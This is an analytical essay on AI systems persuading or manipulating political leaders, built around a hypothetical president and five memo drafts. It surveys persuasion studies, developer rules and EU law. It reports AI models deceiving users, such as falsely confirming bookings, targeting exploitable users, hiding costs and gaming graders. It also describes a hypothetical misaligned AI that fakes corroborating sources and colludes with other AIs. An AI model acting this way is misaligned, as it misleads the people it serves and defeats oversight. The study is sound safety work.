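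In experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Hause Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for a candidate shifted voters' preferences by more than video advertisements usually do (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The chatbots persuaded voters mainly by citing facts and evidence, though some of their factual claims were wrong.

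The file on A may still be useful, because a record of what a man craves and whom he resents reveals much more than his age, party and a stated opinion. The participants were also discussing policy with a stranger and had nothing personal to gain.

These studies measured opinions rather than actions such as signing. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which newer models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying information about the issue raised signing least, by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies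 raised it most, by 23.7.

The effect on signing the petition came mostly from people who already supported the cause, and the effect on opinion came mostly from people who did not. So if A opposes the agreement, it is probably best to start with its merits. If he already likes it but keeps putting it off, a reminder that sets a date to sign may do more than another argument. But a petition takes a minute to sign and commits nobody to anything, so these results may not apply to an agreement like A's. The experiment also didn't test appeals to fame or the defeat of a rival, and we still don't know how well those work when an AI makes them.

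All eight strategies worked, with modest differences between them, so the researchers suspect that the hard part is getting people to engage at all. They had paid their participants to talk to the AI, but A is easily bored and might not read past the heading.

### A hidden aim

In those experiments the AI argued for a cause, which is different from advising someone while appearing to be on their side. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to that second case in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some people consulted an assistant that tried to help them. Others consulted one with secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful option, and a third group's assistant had the same instructions plus a list of psychological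 tactics.

In the financial decisions, people who used either manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 28 or 36 percent for those who used the honest assistant (the paper reports both figures). In the personal conflicts, the rates were about 42 percent with the manipulative assistants and 13 percent with the honest one. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial decisions, 13 percent of those who used the simpler manipulative assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29 percent of those who used the one with the tactics.

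The list of tactics made little difference to what people chose, so forbidding flattery and false urgency may not be enough to make an AI adviser safe. An AI with a secret aim could presumably pursue it by other means. However, the decisions were imaginary, and the participants had no staff to check the advice. A's generals would have a good chance of noticing an absurd recommendation in a memo, but less chance of noticing that it left out B's ships.

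### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Some definitions of manipulation, such as Whitfield's, require an intention, like Iago's intention to ruin Othello. A language model may not have any intentions, and if it doesn't, it can't manipulate A under these definitions, however misleading its memo is.

In *Manipulative Machines* (2022), Jessica Pepp and three other philosophers consider several responses to the problem that existing definitions of manipulation don't quite fit machines. One is to adjust the definitions slightly. Another is to say that it hardly matters whether a machine literally manipulates people, as long as we can group it with those who do. The most ambitious is to change the concept of manipulation to suit a world in which people deal with machines all day.

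Klenk's account needs little adjustment because it concerns the function of a method. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues tested a real version of the AI that sends A whichever draft he is most likely to sign. At each turn the system generated at least 12 possible replies, a second model predicted how far each would shift the person's opinion, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. Nobody intended any particular sentence, but the influence was manipulative by Klenk's standard. The procedure was also cheap. It raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model, so a poor ministry could use it as easily as a rich one.

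Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention can reply that the researchers had the intention. This reply works well in most cases. If an aide asks for a memo that hides a proposal's drawbacks, the aide is manipulating A and the AI is the instrument. The reply works less well if a company rewarded its model for memos that leaders accepted, without checking how the memos persuaded them, and the model learned to put drawbacks in annexes, because the company may have wanted only to satisfy its customers.

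The difference is small for A. Either way, the annex contains costs he hasn't read, and he can fairly object to that. The difference matters more when he looks for someone to blame. He can sack a human adviser, but with an AI he would have to ask who trained it, who chose to use it in his office, and whether they could have known what it had learned to do. The model's lack of intention seems a poor reason to excuse those people.

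### The file, made cheap

Post's colleagues profiled Sadat decades before chatbots, so the wrong involved in using detailed knowledge of a leader's psychology is older than AI. AI enlarges it because a peace group or a lobbyist can now produce the kind of profile that once took an intelligence agency.

Simulation also lets officials rehearse. Garely imagines them running the same meeting countless times to learn whether an opponent responds to flattery or pressure. This may work less well than it sounds. Suppose an official tries 500 drafts on a simulated A, each with a true 45 percent chance of success, and the simulation's estimates are typically off by 10 points in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best-looking draft will score about 75 percent. The extra 30 points are simulation error, but the official will believe that he has found A's weak spot.

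Leaders may also change their behaviour once they expect others to simulate them. The Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* suggested in 2024 that leaders might restrict access to data about themselves, or act unpredictably to confuse the models. That would be especially bad for missile notification, because a deliberately unpredictable president would make it harder for B's officers to tell a test from an attack.

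### Advising both presidents

A and B might well use the same model. A human adviser who secretly worked for both would have a conflict of interest, which lawyers have long had rules against. With an AI, the same conflict could arise without anyone deciding on it, because two offices could buy the same product without knowing about each other.

Sharing a model isn't always harmful. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with help from the same AI. Depending on the game, it advised them, commented on their plans, or could play for them if they let it. The groups' total gains rose significantly only when players could let the AI play for them. The AI's offers created more joint value than the players' own, but players who only received advice tended to alter or ignore it. When some players handed over their turns, the others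 gained too. However, the game gave players no reason for resentment, and it gave the AI no reason to play one player's vanity against another's.

Suppose an AI sends Draft 5 to two resentful presidents, telling each that the other is about to sign. Both hurry to sign, so both statements come true. Neither president ends up with a false belief, but the AI has rushed both into signing without weighing the merits. If it sends Draft 3 to both instead, each expects to outdo the other, and at least one will be disappointed. Even Draft 2 needs a change, because the presidents may race if both learn that signing first brings credit. An AI that drafts for both should therefore propose that they sign together.

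The same model may also advise its two customers differently. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* reports that CSIS researchers asked eight models tens of thousands of questions about international crises. The models tended to recommend more aggressive policies to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. Those models are now old, but if the pattern persisted, A and B could get different advice on identical questions because of their nationalities, and neither would see the other's answer.

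Disclosure would deal with much of this. An AI firm could tell each president's office that the other side may use its model, and guarantee that nothing passes between the two accounts. A would then know to get a second opinion on anything the AI told him about B.

### The same advice everywhere

The Philadelphia Inquirer found that Congress has approved only a handful of chatbots for official work. Other governments choose from much the same list, so a mistake in one model could reach many governments at once.

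Suppose 20 governments are considering a flawed treaty, and each has an adviser with a 10 percent chance of missing the flaw. If the advisers err independently, two governments on average will miss it, and the chance that all 20 do is practically zero. If the governments share one model that makes the same mistake everywhere, the average is still two, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 20 miss it. In an agreement between only two countries, sharing the model raises the chance that both miss the flaw from 1 percent to 10 percent. Real models vary their answers, so the true figures would fall between those for independent advisers and those for identical ones.

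A habit of appealing to fame would spread in the same way. If a president learns from his advisers to judge proposals by the headlines they will earn, his country suffers, but its neighbours can see what went wrong. That comparison may be impossible if 20 presidents learn the habit from the same popular model, because every neighbour could be making the same mistake.

None of this gives A a stronger complaint than he would have against a human adviser who sent the same memo. It does increase the responsibility of whoever sets the model's behaviour. A minister might bury the costs just once, for the sake of peace. If a developer lets a model do so for a good cause, that becomes a policy, which the model will apply in every case it classifies as a good cause, including those it misclassifies.

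### Whom the AI serves

Rulers have always had disloyal advisers, but a disloyal human adviser knows whom he is working for. An AI in A's office answers to both the aide who types the request and the company that trained it. A government might pressure the company, and someone might have tampered with the training data. Possibly no one, including the company, knows whether the model has goals of its own.

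A also can't tell much from the side the AI takes. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which four leading models argued for immigration or against the minimum wage, as researchers assigned, in every conversation. A lawyer will also argue either side, but everyone in court knows who her client is, while A may not know whose instructions the AI is following.

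This difference comes closest to creating a new wrong, because it removes the excuse diplomats rely on. A can't discount for an interest nobody can identify. The AI can state at the top of a memo who asked for it and what that person hopes to achieve, which would settle the ordinary cases. But it can't vouch for its own training, and while that remains true, it has less claim than a human envoy to the customary allowance for flattery and one-sided argument.

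### Mediators and better terms

If an AI can improve an agreement until both sides want it, it doesn't need to appeal to anyone's vanity. Suppose A and B disagree about how precisely to describe the launch area and how many hours' notice to give, and each divides 100 points between the two issues by importance. A puts 70 on keeping the area vague and 30 on short notice, while B puts 30 on a precise area and 70 on long notice. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points. If A gets his vague area and B gets her long notice, each gets 70.

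Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested how well an AI finds such trades. Each of 164 human sellers argued about a basketball jersey with an angry buyer played by an AI. The disputes had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators, and the sellers' negative emotions fell after the AI mediator spoke.

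The AI mediator did not clearly produce more agreements. Talks broke down 47 percent of the time with the AI, 58 percent with a human mediator and 54 percent with no mediator, and differences of that size could easily be chance. There was weak evidence that the AI helped the two sides gain more in total when their priorities differed. It could also see how each side had ranked the issues, an advantage it would rarely have between rival states.

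The study shows that status can enter a negotiation in an acceptable way, not that good terms make appeals to status unnecessary. The sellers put about 61 of their 100 points on reviews and apologies, which concern reputation at least as much as money. The AI addressed reputation openly, for example by proposing that the buyer apologise and the seller take down a bad review. A's wish for credit could be handled in the same way, by proposing a joint announcement or a named ceremony that B can see and bargain over.

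An AI can also find out what someone wants by asking. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, had 38 students prepare for a dispute between roommates by talking to an AI or a professional mediator. The AI's estimates of the students' priorities had 36 percent less error than the professionals'. But 37 percent of its messages contained some form of approval, which nobody had asked for, against 19 percent for the humans, and users complained that it was too positive. Students who had talked to the AI afterwards rated the issues as slightly more important to them, while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an AI that keeps reassuring A could leave him less willing to trade. When the researchers told the AI to validate less and challenge vague answers, the share of its messages containing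 approval fell to 17 percent.

Whether the adviser can leave out A's vanity probably depends on why A is refusing. If his generals fear B's ships, a vaguer launch area may be all he needs, and a line about his place in history would add nothing. If he won't read a proposal unless it promises headlines, no trade-off will help until something gets him to read it.

### How persuasive could an AI adviser become?

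The experiments so far involved short conversations with an unfamiliar AI. A 2026 forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that the real danger comes from an AI someone has known for a long time. In the post's hypothetical example, a politician's AI has been right again and again. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tries to convince him of something false, that a trusted human adviser is undermining him. A think tank report, his chief of staff and a stream of letters from voters all support the claim, but all of them trace back to the same AI. When he asks for the case against it, the AI gives him the weakest arguments available, and it never sounds as if it is trying to persuade him.

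The author thinks such an AI could convince people only of things slightly outside what they would normally accept, not that 1 + 1 = 3. Hiding the mention of B's ships in an annex would require far less persuasive ability than that.

The post answers the objection that governments will adopt AI slowly by saying that they are already adopting it, and reports from Congress support this. It answers the objection that people are stubborn by arguing that they believe what benefits them, and that they benefit from trusting a competent adviser. Experiments give this second objection some support. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, ten times as much computing power in training was associated with only about 1.6 more points of persuasion, and personal data added less than half a point. But participants talked for only about nine minutes with an AI they had no history with, so the study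 did not test the trust an AI could earn over a year of good advice, which the post's argument depends on.

The last objection is that somebody will expose the lie. The author doubts this because people often cling to false beliefs, and a second AI might be unable to contradict the first or might even collude with it. This is the most speculative part of the case, and the author acknowledges assuming that the AIs' aims are hard to correct. The author also gives too little weight to people who have their own information, such as A's admirals, who know where B's ships are without relying on an AI and have strong reasons to tell him.

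That protection lasts only if A still hears from them directly. The post recommends having rival AIs check each other and making it hard for copies of a model to coordinate across a government, for instance by not giving them a large shared memory. As a simpler precaution, A's office could also have the admirals write their own page on the agreement and give it to him without having the AI summarize it first.

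## Writing a rule for a trained model

A's office can protect him by keeping the admirals' page separate from the AI's summary. But the company that trains the model decides what the model will write. That company needs a rule that works for a foreign ministry and a lobbyist as well as for A's own staff. Two large developers have published partial answers, and the European Union has a law on the subject.

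### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

The AI company Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a long document about the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's outputs may fall short of it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) allows Claude to influence people by "appealing to emotions or self-interest in ways that are accurate and relevant". But it forbids Claude to convince people that something is true by appealing to their self-interest, for example by bribing them. These rules are consistent because a benefit can be a reason to act without being evidence for a belief. So Claude may mention the credit as a reason for A to sign, but not to reassure him about B's ships.

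When Claude advises A in its own voice, its other honesty rules determine whether most of the drafts are acceptable. Draft 2 follows them. Draft 3 does not, because Claude must not create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. The praise in Draft 4 breaks the rule against telling even white lies, and Draft 5 breaks the rule against sounding more confident than Claude is.

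These rules cover only what Claude itself asserts. Askell and colleagues write that the rules "say nothing about whether Claude should help users" with tasks that involve deception or manipulation. Suppose an aide to A's defence minister asks Claude for Draft 3 and sends it under the minister's name. Claude has told A nothing, so its rules on avoiding harm apply, and they require it to weigh the likely harms of helping against the benefits. Claude generally treats harm that somebody else does with its help as less serious than harm it does directly.

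One example of unacceptable help in the document is assisting someone who wants to manipulate another person into self-harm. Draft 3 manipulates A into a treaty that is good for him and his country, so a model that considered only outcomes might agree to write it. Claude is also supposed to give weight to honesty and people's autonomy, so it might refuse, and the document leaves the decision to Claude's judgment.

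The answer can also depend on how the user phrases the request. If B's foreign ministry has Claude negotiate with A directly, Claude must be honest and considerate towards him, though it need not represent his interests. If the ministry asks for a letter that the ministry will sign and send, that requirement no longer clearly applies, even if A would read the same words.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

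OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT, has a firmer rule about third parties. It forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or group, and no user or business customer can override this. In one example, a user asks for a letter that would turn his neighbour John against the mayor by playing on John's insecurities. The model should refuse, and can offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at John. It should respond in much the same way to a minister who asks for Draft 3.

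The rule might also exclude Draft 2. In another example, a 41-year-old father who is interested in AI policy asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments and information on the subjects he cares about, but it shouldn't tailor its persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The same trick would work with A, since a model can't easily tell whether "persuade me, I'm the president" comes from the president. But any letter to a head of government is written for one reader, and it's unclear whether one accurate sentence about credit would count as manipulation.

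The rule also covers only political views. If a banker wanted to use a chief executive's rivalry with a competitor to get him to overpay for a company, as Boston Scientific did for Guidant, the request would be about business, and OpenAI's general rule against lying would apply instead. That rule protects third parties and counts deliberately withholding important information as a kind of lie, but it is a default that users can override with explicit instructions. OpenAI adds that people who use a model's output to mislead others may be breaking its usage policies.

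A is better protected when he is the user, because the model must never steer its user to advance its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis.

OpenAI has revised the document twice since October 2025. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* cover guidance on teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, but list no change to the rules on manipulation.

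### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative uses of AI. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The main ban applies only if a system meets all of its conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. Because an effect is enough, nobody has to prove that the AI intended anything.

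The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They aren't binding, but they show how regulators are likely to interpret the ban. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, in which the persuader is open about their aims and gives people accurate information so they can decide for themselves. Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and regulators should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible.

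If the missile agreement is good for both countries, the ban probably doesn't cover any of the five drafts. Draft 5 is deceptive and Draft 3 hides information A needs, but neither is likely to cause significant harm. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the law requires outcome harm, and A has suffered only process harm.

The result could change if the agreement were bad. Suppose that by watching the tests from its ships, B could learn enough to shoot down A's missiles in a war. Drafts 3 and 5 would then probably meet every condition, since the harm to A's citizens counts. Draft 4 would be harder to prosecute, because the prosecutor would have to show that a line of praise had appreciably impaired a president's judgment. Drafts 1 and 2 would still be lawful, because they use no manipulative technique.

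A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, which leaves out vanity and resentment. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government could argue that a memo on missile tests qualifies. A developer who wants to protect leaders therefore can't simply train its model to obey this law.

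### A candidate rule

Askell and colleagues generally prefer to give Claude good judgment and explain their reasons, because rigid rules fail in unforeseen situations. But they accept that rules work better when mistakes are very harmful, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. A memo to a president about missiles meets all three conditions.

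The rule below is this reference's own construction, and no developer or government has adopted it. It draws on the positions described so far. A model may appeal to a leader's personal gain only if:

1. every claim in the proposal is true as far as the model can tell, and no more confident than the evidence allows;
2. the material costs are as prominent as the benefits;
3. the personal gain is relevant to the decision, and the model could tell the leader why it mentioned it;
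4. someone could defend the proposal to the public on its merits, without mentioning the leader's gain;
5. the model did not choose any appeal because it weakens the leader's judgment.

A cost is material if a sensible president who learned of it might refuse to sign or ask for different terms. Prominence depends on the reader. A clearly labelled annex might be prominent enough for most presidents, but not for A, because the AI knows he will skip it.

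Requiring a public defence protects A's citizens, who can be harmed even when A knows exactly what he is signing. It rules out the second pact, which gives the two presidents an institute but adds nothing to anyone's security. The condition on weakened judgment, which comes from Klenk and Rudinow, covers tricks that use only true and relevant statements, such as mentioning the headlines on every page.

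A developer who trains a model on the rule should include the reasons for it. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained on even a narrow rule may draw broad conclusions about its own character. In their example, a model trained to always recommend professional help concludes that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A model that learned never to mention a leader's reputation might similarly start leaving out anything awkward.

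### What the model would have to disclose

The usual disclosure test is whether someone could describe an influence to its target without embarrassment or loss of effect. Embarrassment is a poor check on a model, which may never feel any. Checking for loss of effect isn't enough either, because experiments on defaults have shown that an influence can still work after it is disclosed. A better test for a model is whether A would have a fair complaint after reading an honest note explaining each choice in the draft.

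The clause in Draft 1 needs no explanation, since everyone knows what a prize is for. The note on Draft 2 would say that the AI mentioned the credit because it is likely and he would probably want to know. He might dislike learning that there is a file on him, but the credit would be just as likely, and he would already have read the costs. The note on Draft 3 would say that the generals' worries are in the annex because he doesn't read annexes. He could fairly object, and he would also turn to the annex.

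Askell and colleagues use a similar idea when they define deception to cover false beliefs that people wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. The weakness is that a model may be unable to identify why it chose a sentence, or may give a tidier reason than the real one. So a developer also needs a record of how the system produced the draft, including any scores it used to choose between versions.

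### The rule applied to the five drafts

The AI might be advising A, drafting for someone else, or pursuing a goal of its own. The table gives the result for each draft in each role, assuming that the agreement is good and that whoever commissioned the draft admits having done so.

| Draft | A's adviser | Drafting for someone else | Agent with its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1: public prize** | Passes if the judges are independent and A sees the drawbacks | Passes if A also knows who is paying for the prize | Fails until a human approves the goal |
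| **2: accurate credit, full merits** | Passes | Passes | Fails until a human approves the goal |
| **3: rivalry first, costs in annex** | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| **4: insincere praise** | Fails | Fails in a private memo, passes as a toast | Fails |
| **5: invented urgency** | Fails | Fails | Fails |

When a model drafts for B's foreign ministry, a literal reading of the rule would make the ministry present the fears of A's generals as prominently as its own arguments, which no ministry would do and no president would expect. The standard Askell and colleagues set for negotiation is more reasonable here. A declared outsider can argue its own side and leave the other side to A's staff, as long as it doesn't mislead the president or use what it knows of his habits to hide a drawback from him. A's defence minister can't do the same, because the president relies on him to explain the drawbacks.

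With that adjustment, the ministry could send A a shorter version of Draft 2 that left his generals to give their own views. It still couldn't send Draft 3, because the AI used a file on what A doesn't read to decide where to put the costs.

Moving the costs to the first page would improve Draft 3 but wouldn't make it acceptable. The AI opened with B because A resents her, and it expects his resentment to make him give the costs less thought.

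The praise in Draft 4 is acceptable only in a toast that the AI writes for a minister to deliver, because A would read the same words in a private memo as a real assessment, no matter who signed the memo.

An agent with its own goal fails even with Draft 2, because A and the agent's user could both fairly complain if they learned that nobody had asked for the memo. Suppose someone told the agent to look for ways to reduce the risk of war, and it decided by itself to get this agreement signed. It can propose that plan to its user, and if the user approves, it is drafting for someone else. A disclosure rule can't deal with an undetected aim that training left in a model and that the model itself can't report. Developers have to find such aims by testing.

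### Where the conditions conflict

Diplomats often save a leader's face by not explaining what they are doing. Suppose leader A has publicly sworn never to give B notice of anything. The AI suggests that both countries send their notices to a joint register, so that A can say he is informing the register. It can tell A frankly why it proposed this, and he will probably be pleased. If it told the newspapers why, the wording would no longer save his face.

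The rule allows this because it requires disclosure only to A, the target, while the agreement just has to be defensible to everyone else. Voters can see that A is giving notice and judge whether that is wise. Under the same rule, an AI could have helped the Kennedys draft their private offer on the missiles in Turkey, because Khrushchev knew all the terms and Kennedy believed that most people would consider the trade fair. The AI could also have kept quiet about the offer afterwards, but it could not have written a public statement denying the trade, because that would have been false. This would have made it less useful than Sorensen, and some secret bargains may need someone who is willing to lie.

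Confidentiality is a harder problem. The file on A may be classified, or the ministry that owns it may have told the AI not to mention it. If A asks whether there is a file, Anthropic's approach to confidential instructions suggests that the AI can decline to discuss it but must not deny that it exists. OpenAI also prefers refusing to lying, but considers revealing explicitly confidential information worse than either. Its models may therefore lie as a last resort, when even a refusal would reveal the secret.

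The candidate rule has to follow Anthropic's position, since a false denial would break the condition on truth. If the AI can't explain an appeal without revealing the file, it should leave the appeal out. The AI would usually lose little by doing so, because A's speeches probably make it obvious that he likes credit. Appeals that only a secret file could suggest are also the ones most likely to play on a weakness.

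The costs may also be secret. A can read which of B's ships worry his admirals, but the public can't. His government could still admit publicly that the agreement gives away some military information and explain why it accepts that. If it can't say even this much, nobody outside the government can tell whether the agreement is defensible, and the AI should ask A to show the terms to a committee of legislators who are allowed to see secrets.

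The AI also has to trade accuracy against prominence, because A reads only one page and giving every cost with its proper uncertainty would take five. It should put the costs most likely to change his mind on the first page in plain words and leave the qualifications for later. It can also open with the sentence about credit if A won't read the page otherwise.

### Would good proposals fail?

The strongest objection to the rule is that following it might save fewer people. On the figures assumed earlier, a model that sends Draft 2 because it refuses to write Draft 3 saves an average of 75 fewer lives a year.

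That argument would be powerful if the model could be sure the agreement was good. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, since its answer is in effect a policy for all of them. Suppose 1,000 officials ask for a memo like Draft 3. All of them believe in their proposals, but only 600 of the proposals are good and 400 are bad. If the leader signs, each good proposal gives the country 1 unit of benefit and each bad one does 2 units of harm. When memos state the costs openly, leaders sign 45 percent of the good proposals and, because they can see the costs, only 10 percent of the bad ones, for a net benefit of 270 − 80 = 190. When memos bury the costs, leaders sign 60 percent of both kinds, and the net result is 360 − 480 = −120.

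More generally, if g is the share of proposals that are good, burying the costs does better only when

0.60g − 1.20(1 − g) > 0.45g − 0.20(1 − g),

which requires g to be above about 87 percent. These numbers are invented, and a model that was very good at picking sound proposals might clear the bar. But leaders would eventually learn that its memos hide things, and they would start to distrust the honest ones too.

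The rule also leaves the AI other ways to get a good proposal accepted, such as improving the terms, proposing a prize, or explaining the risk of war more vividly. If war really is hours away and nothing honest has worked, a human adviser can write Draft 3 herself and take responsibility for it afterwards, as Walzer would expect. A model trained to do the same would do it whenever somebody convinced it there was an emergency. Some good proposals will still fail under the rule, and its supporters have to accept that.

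### Would clever manipulation pass?

Other critics will think the rule is too lax. A model that picked the most lulling of a thousand accurate drafts would break the condition on weakened judgment, but A couldn't check this, because the condition concerns how the model chose and A sees only the draft it picked. Hausman and Welch's complaint about nudges also applies, because a model can meet a requirement that it *could* disclose something without ever disclosing it.

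Both problems have partial remedies. The developer can forbid the system to rank drafts by how likely the leader is to agree, and an auditor can check this from the system's records without guessing at a motive. The developer can also require actual rather than hypothetical disclosure, in a line at the top of each memo that names whoever asked for it, states whether the AI used personal information about the leader, and explains why the memo mentions any personal benefit. The AI then couldn't use a confidential file for this purpose, which seems right. These measures wouldn't catch a model that had learned in training to write soothing prose, because it would have no scores to record.

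Critics can also point out that the rule applies to one memo at a time. Every memo A receives could pass with a single accurate sentence about credit, and after a few years he might still judge proposals mainly by the headlines they would bring him. No rule for a single draft can prevent that. His office could reduce the damage by having the AI put the sentence about credit on a separate sheet, and giving him that sheet only after he has written down his opinion of the proposal.

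## Training and testing a model against the rule

A model can break a rule about appeals to a leader's personal gain even if its developer writes the rule into its instructions. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, so a model rewarded for pleasing people may learn to do it in ways its developer never intended.

### What models learn from approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had other models play the users. The users wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice on whether to do something harmful, or answers to political questions. After each round of conversations, the researchers retrained the model to produce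 more of what the users had liked.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Users disliked hearing that a booking had failed, so the model learned to tell them it had gone through. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the bad consequences, much as Draft 3 withholds the costs from A.

In a further experiment, only some of the users seeking emotional support were exploitable. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they gave it good ratings when it encouraged their bad habits. The other users gave good ratings for sensible advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their bad habits, while still treating everyone else properly.

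Adding safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, hardly reduced the harm. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped only in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying, but it learned to talk users out of the booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often did not detect the change. When 2 percent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Safety examples improved some scores without making the model much safer.

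The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The models are also small and old, although the same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), reused three of the four tasks. In the task about harmful choices, it defined exploitable users by how much their messages seemed to seek validation, a description that would fit A well. It found that safety training could increase or reduce the harm, depending on how the researchers had designed the task, so developers can't count on ordinary safety training to fix this.

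### If the reward were a signature

A company that sells an AI to governments might reward the model whenever a leader accepts its proposal. The leader's signature would then replace the thumbs-up as the reward signal. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can't learn to exploit one rater's quirks. But this model would have a great deal of information about A, because it has his file.

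An example with invented numbers shows what the model would learn. Suppose it writes 1,000 memos, 980 to careful leaders and 20 to leaders like A. Both groups sign 45 percent of the time when the costs are on the first page. When the costs are in an annex, careful leaders find them and sign 30 percent of the time, while leaders like A sign 60 percent of the time.

| Where the model puts the costs | Signatures from careful leaders | Signatures from leaders like A | Total |
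|---|---|---|---|
| **First page for everyone** | 441 | 9 | 450 |
| **Annex for everyone** | 294 | 12 | 306 |
| **Annex only for leaders like A** | 441 | 12 | 453 |

The model earns most by being honest with 980 leaders and hiding the costs from 20. The company would see its acceptance rate rise from 45 to 45.3 percent and would have no reason to suspect anything.

It would be safer to score the memo before the leader sees it, so that the leader's decision can't affect the score. Graders who know the costs could check whether the memo states them clearly. But graders can also be fooled. If they rejected only memos that put the costs in an annex, the model might learn to put them on the first page in wording so dull that readers miss them, just as the booking assistant replaced a lie with a discouraging question.

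### How often a model manipulates, and how well it works

The developer then has to test the model. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) from how much it changes what people believe or do (its efficacy). They measured both for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion on a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two made-up food supplements. Some then discussed the choice with the model for at least five exchanges, while others read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they answered again and could act on their answer, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

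The model always had a covert goal of winning the person over to one side. In one version, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it no such instruction and told it not to deceive people or invent information.

An AI judge then checked the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found them in 30.3 percent of responses when the researchers had asked the model for them, and in 8.8 percent when the model had only the covert goal. The lower figure is more worrying for A's office, because an aide who wants A's signature is unlikely to ask the model explicitly for manipulation.

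More cues did not reliably increase influence. Among people who initially disagreed with the model or the cards on a policy question, about 31 percent switched sides after reading the cards, 46 percent after talking to the model given only a goal, and 49 percent after talking to the model given manipulative instructions. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance.

Results differed in the other subject areas. In finance, the odds that someone switched funds were at least three times as high with either version of the model as with the cards. In health, the model given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views, and only the version with manipulative instructions was better than the cards at changing minds.

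People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, in which case the appeal did not cause the resistance.

A developer can't infer that a model is harmless just because its manipulative tactics fail, or that it is honest just because it persuades people without obvious ones. Results from one group of people also may not apply to another. Of 24 comparisons between Indian participants and British or American ones, 22 showed a significant difference.

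### What current tests look for

The AI judge checked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, raising doubts about the people and institutions around someone, and raising doubts about that person's own perception. The list does not include flattery or appeals to personal rivalry. The judge would probably flag Draft 5 for false urgency, but it would have no category for the praise in Draft 4. Draft 3 might also go unflagged, unless its first page maligned B.

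The cues come from a wider taxonomy in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The taxonomy includes flattery and sycophancy as ways for a model to build trust. It also includes adapting to someone's psychological profile, leaving out relevant information, and offering illusory rewards. A tester could use it to catch Draft 4 and at least part of Draft 3.

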